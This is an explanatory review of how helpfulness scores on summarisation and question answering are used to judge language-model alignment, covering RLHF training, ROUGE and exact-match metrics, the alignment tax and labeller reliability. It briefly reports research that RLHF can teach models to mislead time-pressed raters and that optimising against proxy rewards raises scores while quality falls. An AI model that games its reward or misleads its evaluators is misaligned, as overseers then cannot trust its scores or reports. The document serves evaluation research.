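# Helpfulness scores on summarisation and question answering as a measure of how well a language model is aligned

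## What is being measured, and why these two tasks

A language model learns to produce text by predicting what comes next. After this training it can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it again to behave as people want, a process usually called alignment. To find out whether it worked, researchers often ask the model to summarise texts or answer questions, and measure how helpful the results are. They take a high score as evidence that the model is aligned, or at least better aligned than before.

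How good that evidence is depends on what "helpful" means and on who, or what, does the judging.

### What "helpful" means

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) gives a widely used definition of an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task or question, as concisely as it can. It asks for missing details and steers people away from ill-informed requests, such as asking to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses confidence that matches how often it is right. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

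An appendix to the same paper defines helpfulness more strictly, as always trying to do what is in people's best interests. Under that definition, the three criteria become largely the same. People value the truth, so an assistant that deceives them also fails to help them. Askell and colleagues list honesty separately mainly because they think it deserves its own attention. The criteria can still conflict when more than one person is involved, such as when a user wants help with a bomb to use on others.

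The two definitions are not equally easy to measure. A reader can see from the output whether the model attempted the task, but it is much harder to tell whether the output served somebody's best interests. Later work mostly took a practical approach. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say that a helpful model should help users solve their task. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose not to define the word and let the crowdworkers who compared responses interpret it as they saw fit.

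All of these treat helpfulness as how far an output gives a person what they need. In everyday use, though, the word covers both looking useful and being useful.

### From real help to a proxy score

A helpfulness score may represent any of four things. The first is real help, meaning that the person got what they needed. The second is careful approval, the judgment of an expert with plenty of time and access to the sources. The third is hurried approval, the weaker judgment of one person under time pressure, which is what most human ratings record. The fourth is a proxy score, a program's prediction of what a human rater would say. Many published numbers are proxy scores.

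Three of these have formal counterparts in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), each a function that takes an input and an output and returns a number. The "oracle" reward, $R^*$, represents what the developers truly want. In practice it usually comes from experts, often several together, with no time limit. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, comes from individuals with limited time, who take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much. In the paper's question-answering study, raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

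Wen and colleagues use $R^*$ for both what really helps a person and what a person would approve after careful thought. Combining the two matters little for a multiple-choice question about a passage, because the person mostly wants the right answer. It is more of a problem for open requests. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers had not written the prompts they were judging, so a labeller could misjudge what the user wanted. Giving labellers more time would not fully fix that.

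Bai and colleagues reprint a test item from Askell and colleagues' evaluation set that shows how ratings of helpfulness can differ from real help. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other describes the Electoral College at some length, but gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250 (the true figures are 538 and 270). The evaluation set labels the first reply as better. A careful expert would catch the errors in the second, but a hurried rater could easily judge it much more helpful, and a proxy built from such ratings would repeat the mistake. Neither reply provides much real help. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

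Another problem arises when the same people supply the training data and evaluate the finished model, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) call perilous in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Such an evaluation can show that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, but not that their ratings capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirk in how the raters work.

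### Why summaries and answers

Summarisation and question answering became standard tests because they fall between tasks such as arithmetic, which a program can mark, and tasks such as writing poetry, which nobody can check against a source. Assessing a summary takes judgement, because two good summaries of one article may share few words and balance brevity and coverage differently, but a reader can still check each summary against the article.

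In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study whose design many later ones follow, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues chose summarisation as a subjective task whose quality is hard to quantify without human judgement. They also noted that its errors are easy to notice and do little damage. In the longer term, they worried about more capable systems, whose mistakes would be subtler and more serious. Obvious, low-harm errors make summarisation a convenient test, but they also make it unlike the cases that motivated the research.

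The two tasks also make up a minority of what people do with language models. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors categorise a sample of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Open question answering accounted for 12.4%, question answering from a supplied text for 2.6%, and summarisation for 4.2%, while free generation of text accounted for 45.6%. Bai and colleagues class summarisation with Python coding, as a specialised skill that developers can combine with alignment training, rather than as part of general helpfulness.

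"Question answering" also covers several different tests. Short-answer questions ask for a fact such as a name or date, and a marker compares the response with a key. Passage-based questions come with a text that contains the answer. For example, in QuALITY, the dataset in the study by Wen and colleagues, each long passage has a question with four options, and three to five people working without a time limit settled which option is right. Long-form questions call for a paragraph or more of explanation. No key can list every good response, so the rater must weigh accuracy against completeness, clarity and tone, often without a source. Short-answer and passage-based responses can therefore be checked for correctness without relying on the rater's judgement, while scores for long-form answers usually depend on a rater's approval.

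### How the training works

Most of these scores evaluate reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The study by Stiennon and colleagues shows each stage of the method.

The researchers took their material from Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They started with an existing dataset of about three million such posts, removed duplicates, and kept only forums that a general reader could follow. They also dropped posts of more than 512 tokens and kept only those whose author's summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, so that differences in length would distort the comparisons less. This left 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5% for validation. When later papers refer to the TL;DR dataset, most mean this filtered set. About two thirds of its posts concern relationships, so it covers a narrow range of writing.

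The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example outputs, here the summaries people wrote of their own posts. This training penalises a harmless change of wording much as it penalises an invented fact, and it teaches the model to copy poor examples as well as good ones.

The researchers then collected 64,832 human comparisons. In each one, a labeller saw two summaries of the same post and recorded, on a nine-point scale, which was better and how confident they were. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would otherwise have resolved. The instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and less to brevity and style. The researchers trained the labellers, paid them by the hour and answered their questions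 in a shared chat room. They taught them to apply the researchers' own standard, that a good summary conveys the post faithfully to someone who will read only the summary.

From the comparisons the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a post and a summary and returns a single number. They built it from the SFT model by adding an output layer for the score, and trained it to minimise this loss:

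$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_i) - r_\theta(x, y_{1-i})\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is the index (0 or 1) of the one the labeller chose, so $y_i$ is the winner and $y_{1-i}$ the loser. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that the labeller picks $y_i$ is 50%. If $y_i$ leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. The loss is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's and grows quickly when it is well below.

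The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Truth and the reader's needs affect the loss only to the extent that they influenced what the labellers chose.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, receives a reward for it, and adjusts itself to earn more. This stage needs no reference summaries, so it could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts. The reward is:

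$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log\left[\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$. In the second, $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to that summary, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original SFT model assigned to it. If training has made the summary much more likely, the logarithm is large and the reward falls. $\beta$ sets how strongly the logarithm affects the reward. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the second term is called the "KL penalty". For the larger of the two final models, with 6.7 billion parameters, $\beta$ was 0.05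 and the divergence was about 14, so the penalty lowered the average reward by about 0.7 points.

The penalty discourages the model from settling on one narrow way of writing. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its predictions are most reliable. OpenAI's plain-language account of the project calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences", since it was trained on few comparisons and a narrow range of summaries. Training too hard against such a proxy can raise the score while real quality falls, a failure known as over-optimisation.

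Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues later asked theirs to rank between four and nine. The core method has barely changed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe RLHF as a predominant approach and set out the same pairwise comparison and KL penalty.

### Comparing the results

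A reward model can also improve outputs without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the SFT model writes n summaries of one post, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The SFT model needs no further training, and the optimisation is weaker than in reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the SFT model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 when n is 64.

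Whatever the training method, researchers usually report a win rate, the share of inputs on which a judge prefers one output over another. The comparison may be with the reference text supplied with the dataset, as in the main comparison by Stiennon and colleagues. It may instead be with another model's output, giving a head-to-head win rate. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with a large SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the range. A win rate of 50% means parity with whatever the model is compared against, so 70% against weak references may be a smaller achievement than 55% against strong ones. Bai and colleagues convert win rates into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. They also convert reward-model scores to Elo, at about 174 points per unit, but this conversion is accurate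 only to the extent that the reward model correctly predicts people's choices.

The choice of test inputs also matters. An in-distribution test uses the same kind of input as training, such as Reddit posts held back from the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of input to check whether the model has learned to summarise text other than Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues used CNN/DailyMail for the second purpose. This dataset pairs articles from the two news outlets with short summaries. The articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. The reference summaries come from the bullet-point "highlights" on the news sites, whose writers often assumed that the reader had seen the headline, which the dataset omits. News writing also puts the main points first, so a program that just copies the first three sentences is a strong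 baseline. This was the main reason the researchers trained on Reddit and kept the news articles for testing.

Two features of this test complicate the comparison. First, the models had read plenty of news in their original training, so the articles were unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data and the human comparisons, which all used Reddit posts. Second, labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between pairs, because the Reddit-trained models wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news. They were also instructed to care less about whether the sentences flowed.

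### The same tests in 2026

Researchers still test new alignment methods on these two tasks. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, propose training on artificial comparisons to protect the privacy of the people whose data is in the real ones. They test their method on TL;DR summaries and on what they call question answering, which uses conversations from OpenAssistant and Anthropic-HH. They use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare each output with the response that people preferred in the test set. Anthropic-HH came from the work of Bai and colleagues and contains comparisons for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a win rate on it may mix the two.

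*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) also uses TL;DR and the Anthropic data, along with a third dataset, UltraFeedback. It reports "gold reward accuracy", which is how often a separate reward model scores the newly aligned model's response above the SFT model's. Despite the name, this is a win rate judged by a reward model, and it doesn't check responses against independently established answers. Both papers present preference alignment as a way to fit models to human values and rank their methods by a proxy score.

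## Scoring outputs against a reference text

The easiest way to score a summary or an answer is to have a program count the words it shares with a reference text. This needs no rater and gives the same result every time. But the score measures resemblance to the reference, which tracks helpfulness more closely on some tasks than on others.

### How the scores work

For summaries, the usual measure is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. One version, ROUGE-N, counts shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Let $c_y(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the output $y$, and $c_r(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference $r$. Then:

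$$P = \frac{\sum_g \min(c_y(g),\, c_r(g))}{\sum_g c_y(g)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_g \min(c_y(g),\, c_r(g))}{\sum_g c_r(g)}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output reproduces. $F$ is high only when both are high. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by each text's length to get $P$ and $R$. Researchers often multiply the result by 100.

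Suppose the reference summary is "The council voted to close the library on Sundays", and two models produce the following:

| Summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to open the library on Sundays | No | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Library users lose Sunday opening after council vote | Yes | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 |

The first summary reverses the decision but shares eight of its nine words with the reference. The second is correct but shares only "library" and "council", so its precision is 2/8 and its recall 2/9. Some versions of ROUGE strip word endings before comparing words, so that "vote" matches "voted". That would raise the correct summary's ROUGE-1 to 0.47, still far below the incorrect summary's score.

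For short answers, researchers use exact match and token F1. Both start by normalising the texts, usually by removing capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is then 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 if they differ:

$$\text{EM}(y, r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{norm}(y) = \text{norm}(r) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit by applying the formula for $F$ above to single words. If a question has several acceptable answers, the program keeps the highest score. The final score is the average over all questions.

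Ouyang and colleagues reprint an item from DROP, a dataset of questions that require some reasoning about a passage. The passage gives the age breakdown of a city, the question is which age group had the second most people, and the target answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes exactly that scores 1 on both measures. "The 25 to 44 group was second, with 15.3% of the population" is just as correct, but its exact match score is 0. Its token F1, by the formula above, is 0.46, because only three of its ten counted words are in the target. The wrong answer "18 to 24" gets a token F1 of 0.33 because it shares the word "to" with the target. Both measures therefore depend on whether the answer is in the expected form as well as whether it is correct.

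### How often ROUGE agrees with readers

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE against their labellers' choices between pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, both generated by the same model at the same settings. They counted how often the labeller preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Summaries written by | ROUGE and labeller agree | Two labellers agree | Larger reward model and labeller agree |
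|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 57.7% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 56.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback | 49.9% | 60.4% | 62.3% |

On the supervised models' summaries, ROUGE matched the labellers' choices only slightly more often than crude rules did. Choosing the longer summary matched them 54% to 57% of the time, and choosing the one that copied more from the post matched them 56% to 58%. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance.

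Part of the fall in ROUGE's agreement with the labellers comes from the comparisons getting harder. When a model writes consistently good summaries, two samples from it differ less in quality, so people also find it harder to choose between them. The labellers' agreement with each other fell from about 21 points above chance to about 10. If ROUGE's margin over chance had also halved, it would have agreed with them about 53% of the time. It agreed 49.9% of the time, with a standard error of 2.1 points. ROUGE may therefore have lost more than the difficulty explains, but the gap could also be due to chance.

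A word-overlap score will probably also stop distinguishing better summaries from worse ones as models improve. Overlap can separate on-topic summaries from off-topic ones. Once every summary is on topic, the remaining differences are in whether the facts are correct and the right details are included, and as the library example shows, a serious error may change only one word. Word order also has little effect on the score. Shuffling a summary's sentences leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged and alters ROUGE-2 only where the sentences join. And when a model writes better summaries than the person who wrote the reference, making them more like the reference can make them worse.

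On the Reddit posts, labellers preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to both the supervised models' summaries and the references, yet the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones. Averaging over thousands of summaries reduces random error, but it can't correct a metric that consistently gives the worse model a higher score.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested optimising for ROUGE. They applied best-of-n sampling to the smaller supervised model, with n as high as 2,048, using either ROUGE or one of three reward models as the score, and asked labellers to judge the results. Quality under ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than under the reward models, and then declined faster. The ROUGE procedure could use the human-written summary of each post, which a deployed system wouldn't have, but picking the sample most like that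 summary was still a poor way to find one that people liked. Reward models also fail when optimised too far, as a later section explains, but they gave more improvement first.

### When the reference is poor

A reference-based score can be no better than its references, and those in CNN/DailyMail, the standard news dataset, are often weak. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate news summaries from 1 to 7, the references averaged 5.54. Summaries made by copying the first three sentences of each article averaged 6.23.

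The copied sentences were about 50% longer, and longer summaries tend to cover more. After an adjustment for length, the copied sentences still scored 5.68. The researchers then checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. Labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher in 20 of them, and the references higher by a similar margin in seven. Of the 20 lower-rated references, 13 left out one of the article's key points and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Both faults probably arose because the references were originally website highlights, not stand-alone summaries. Stiennon and colleagues judged the effect of these faults to be large compared with the differences between models.

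In one example, a news article reports that a Dutch technology firm hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary describes what the robots are made of and who first built them, but does not mention the firm or the event. A labeller gave it 3 out of 7. A model trained on CNN/DailyMail references wrote a similar summary, sharing several phrases with the reference, and scored 4. A model trained only on Reddit posts and human feedback named the firm and the event, and scored 5. ROUGE would score the first model higher because it had learned to leave out the same information as the reference. This also distorts comparisons of how well models generalise to news, as a later section discusses.

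### Long answers

With long-form questions, even a good reference is only one of many possible answers. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, studied this using ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. They built a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph-length answer. It reached the top of the public leaderboard, which ranked systems partly by ROUGE-L. They then calculated what some other ways of "answering" would score on the validation questions:

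| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than two real systems, and the new system scored higher than the human answer. But when volunteers compared the new system's answers with the human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and judged the rest to be ties. The scoring is slightly unfair to the human answers, because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may deliberately say something different, which lowers their answers' overlap with the other references, but that can't explain why repeating the question scored almost as well as a human answer.

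The score also failed to show that the system had learned to ignore the passages it retrieved. When Krishna and colleagues replaced those passages with random ones from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. One reason may be that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so a model could answer many of them from memory.

More sophisticated metrics don't solve the problem. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested 12 automatic metrics against human choices between pairs of answers, including choices by experts in seven fields. ROUGE matched the experts' choices 58% of the time. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to detect similar meanings in different words, matched them 57% and 62% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched them 68% of the time, and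 experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. On human and machine answers from the study by Krishna and colleagues, all three reference-based metrics scored below chance.

Some metrics did better at narrower tasks. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents instead of a reference answer, was the best at predicting judgements of factual accuracy, at 69%, on the data where Xu and colleagues could apply it. They recommend scoring qualities such as factual accuracy separately, because even experts disagree about how to weigh them in an overall verdict.

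*LFQA-E* (2024) tested 17 metrics on long-form answers and again found that automatic metrics fail on them. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) reports that most evaluations still rely on matching strings or n-grams.

### The alignment tax

So far, people's preferences have been more believable than reference-based scores, but a conflict between the two is harder to dismiss when the questions have short, definite answers. The best-known case is InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. But the first version trained with RLHF did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large loss would give people a reason to use more capable models that hadn't been aligned.

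Their remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The new objective adds a second term to the reward $R(x, y)$ described in the previous section:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. The second term is larger when the model assigns that text a higher probability, and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, is the term's weight. The table gives token F1, multiplied by 100, for the largest models on three datasets of questions about a supplied passage. "Few-shot" means that the prompt included worked examples, and "zero-shot" that it didn't.

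| Dataset and prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF plus original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| QuAC, zero-shot | 42.55 | 34.52 | 41.60 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

The added text recovered nearly all the losses when the prompt included examples. Without examples (zero-shot), it recovered much less, and almost nothing on DROP. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already cut the zero-shot DROP score to 15.79, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that loss.

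A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for the added text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its default value in tests on a smaller model, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. The penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, whereas the added text covers a much wider range of writing.

These numbers don't separate lost ability from a changed style of answering. Token F1 falls when a model adds an explanation to a correct answer. The SQuADv2 prompt also told models to write "Not in background" when the passage did not contain the answer, so a model that said this in its own words would lose credit. Examples in the prompt show the expected form, which may be why the repaired model did so much better with them. But some of the lost ability was probably real, because the original RLHF model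 lost 18 points on SQuADv2 even with examples and also scored lower on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where wording cannot matter in this way.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues found that the tax depended on the size of the model. After RLHF, their small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on zero-shot tests and about equally well on few-shot ones, except on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus", and they got it without mixing in any of the original training text. They noted that the feedback had come from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better. They also warned that RLHF narrows the range of text a model is likely to write, so in a rigid test format the model can give every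 valid answer a low probability.

### Recent measurements of the tax

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the tax is now usually small, and that it depends on the training data and on which abilities researchers test. The most direct measurement comes from Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on human choices without a separate reward model, and defined the tax as

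$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

where $C$ is the average score on a set of general tests, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before alignment and $\pi_\theta$ the model after it.

Kim and colleagues sorted the training comparisons into groups by features that might cause forgetting, and trained on each group separately. When they grouped comparisons by how strongly the original model favoured one of the two responses, training on the group with the weakest preference lowered general ability by 0.08 points. Training on a higher-risk group lowered it by 0.84 points, with exactly the same gain in alignment. When they grouped comparisons by the difference in length between the two responses, the losses ranged from 0.38 to 1.77 points. The gains in alignment were between about 2 and 4 points. They measured these by how often the model gave a higher probability to the response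 people had chosen, which is a narrower test than asking people to judge what the model writes.

Other studies found no significant tax. *MAPES* (2026), which trains separate models for different values and merges them, compared several alignment methods on two academic benchmarks and found that the aligned models scored about the same as the original or slightly better. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with alignment-focused data and compared the result with a model trained on the usual mix with the same computing power. The aligned model scored higher on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (76.2% against 71.5%), and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks (30.5% against 23.4%). Both models were gaining new skills during the run, so this comparison tests something slightly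 different from the InstructGPT one. It shows that the alignment data did not crowd out other learning.

The evidence on factual recall is more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reviews several earlier reports that RLHF made models less accurate on factual tests. In its own experiments, however, reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, were better than their base models at one kind of recall, finding facts within a structured body of knowledge.

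Training for capability can also cause forgetting, as alignment training can. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) trained models by supervised fine-tuning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, and found that better performance on the target task came with more forgetting of other abilities. Two of the tests of forgetting concerned safety, so this training can erode alignment too.

Even when alignment training barely lowers benchmark scores, those scores may not match preferences. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) checked whether ordinary benchmark scores ranked pairs of models in the same order as four automatic preference judges. The rankings matched between 43% and 62% of the time, depending on the judge. Benchmark scores may therefore be poor predictors of which model people, or programs that imitate them, would rather use.

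### Where reference scoring still works

Reference scoring works best for short factual questions with one right answer. Krishna and colleagues contrast ELI5 with Natural Questions, a dataset whose answers are short phrases or names. There are few correct ways to write a name or a date, and a list of alternative spellings can cover most of them. The answer also often appears word for word in the source document, which makes it easier to check whether a system used its source.

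Because the score does not depend on a rater's approval, it can also show a drop in performance that raters would miss. InstructGPT's labellers rated responses to customers' prompts, so their ratings would not have shown an 18-point fall on SQuADv2.

The training and test questions in Natural Questions overlap considerably, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. The prompt should specify the form of the answer, or the marker should extract the answer from the response, so that a model does not lose points for wordiness. It also helps to run the simple checks that Krishna and colleagues used, such as scoring a copy of the question or an answer the system produced from random documents. If these score nearly as well as a real answer, the metric is unsuitable for the task.

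## Asking people which output is better

Asking people to compare outputs avoids the main weakness of ROUGE, because a reader can prefer a summary that shares hardly any words with the reference. But the result depends on what the raters look for, how carefully they check, and what they compare the output with.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 60,000 choices by labellers from Scale AI, without a supervised stage first. For the final evaluation, three labellers compared the outputs for each of 1,024 inputs, and the majority vote decided which was better. The table shows how often the feedback-trained model won.

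| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| A supervised model's summary | 97% | 80% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The model achieved a win rate of 96% while writing little of its own text, so that figure alone would overstate how much better its summaries are than those people write. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, skipping openings such as greetings. Taking the first three sentences of the source, with no model, did even better. Labellers preferred them to the reference on 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

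Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model had included only what the source supported in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones. The supervised model did so in only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. Labellers therefore had good reason to prefer copied sentences to the supervised model's work. But Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy could explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They concluded that the labellers were judging by a different standard from the one the researchers intended. The instructions penalised information that was not in the source but did not mention copying, and a labeller who mainly checked for copying could work very fast. The labels also went into training almost as soon as they arrived,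 so by the time the team identified a poor labeller, the model might already have learned from that person's choices.

The agreement rates fit this explanation. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and labellers, but its appendix gives that figure for pairs of labellers.) If the labellers shared a standard that differed from the researchers', they would agree with each other more than with the researchers, as they did here, although a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

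### Better-trained labellers

Several of the same researchers tried again in the study by Stiennon and colleagues. This time they collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the labels, and they taught the labellers the standard they wanted.

The feedback-trained models still beat the references, but by a smaller and more believable margin. Labellers preferred the summaries of the feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger and about 70% for the feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters. Simple copying methods now did poorly on Reddit posts. The change of labellers and instructions probably explains much of that reversal, but the researchers had also filtered the dataset, so the references may have been better too.

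Length could account for part of the models' success. The feedback-trained models had learned to write summaries near the upper limit of 48 tokens. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices, which can be written as

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = a_A - a_B + b \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers a summary from source $A$ to one from source $B$. The terms $a_A$ and $a_B$ represent the quality of each source, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two summaries, and $b$ measures how much length matters. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the remaining terms estimate the preference without the effect of length. With this correction, the larger model's win rate against the references fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about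 a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The correction may be too strict or too lenient. If extra words carry information the reader needs, correcting for length removes part of the real improvement. The formula also assumes that length affects every comparison in the same way.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger feedback-trained model received the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the references. To these labellers, its lead therefore reflected more than length or polish.

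### Raters who also supplied the training data

The same labellers chose between outputs to train the models and then judged the finished models, a practice that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. Stiennon and colleagues mainly defend this by arguing that the labellers applied the researchers' standard about as reliably as the researchers did. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

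That set contained only pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model. On the comparisons behind the main results, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. Either way, the gap that Ziegler and colleagues found between labellers and researchers had closed. Much of the remaining disagreement was probably noise, because using the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time.

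The rate at which labellers agree with researchers can still hide a bias towards the model. Suppose labellers prefer the model's summary to the reference on 70% of pairs and disagree with researchers on 27%. Researchers would also prefer the model's summary 70% of the time if labellers favoured it in half of those disagreements, but only 61% of the time if labellers favoured it in two thirds of them.

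The labellers also agreed with the researchers partly because the researchers kept those who agreed with them often enough and dismissed the lowest performers. This was a sensible way to apply one standard to tens of thousands of comparisons, but it does not show that other readers would share that standard. If both groups gave too much credit to longer summaries, for example, their agreement would not reveal it. A stronger test would use raters who had no part in the training.

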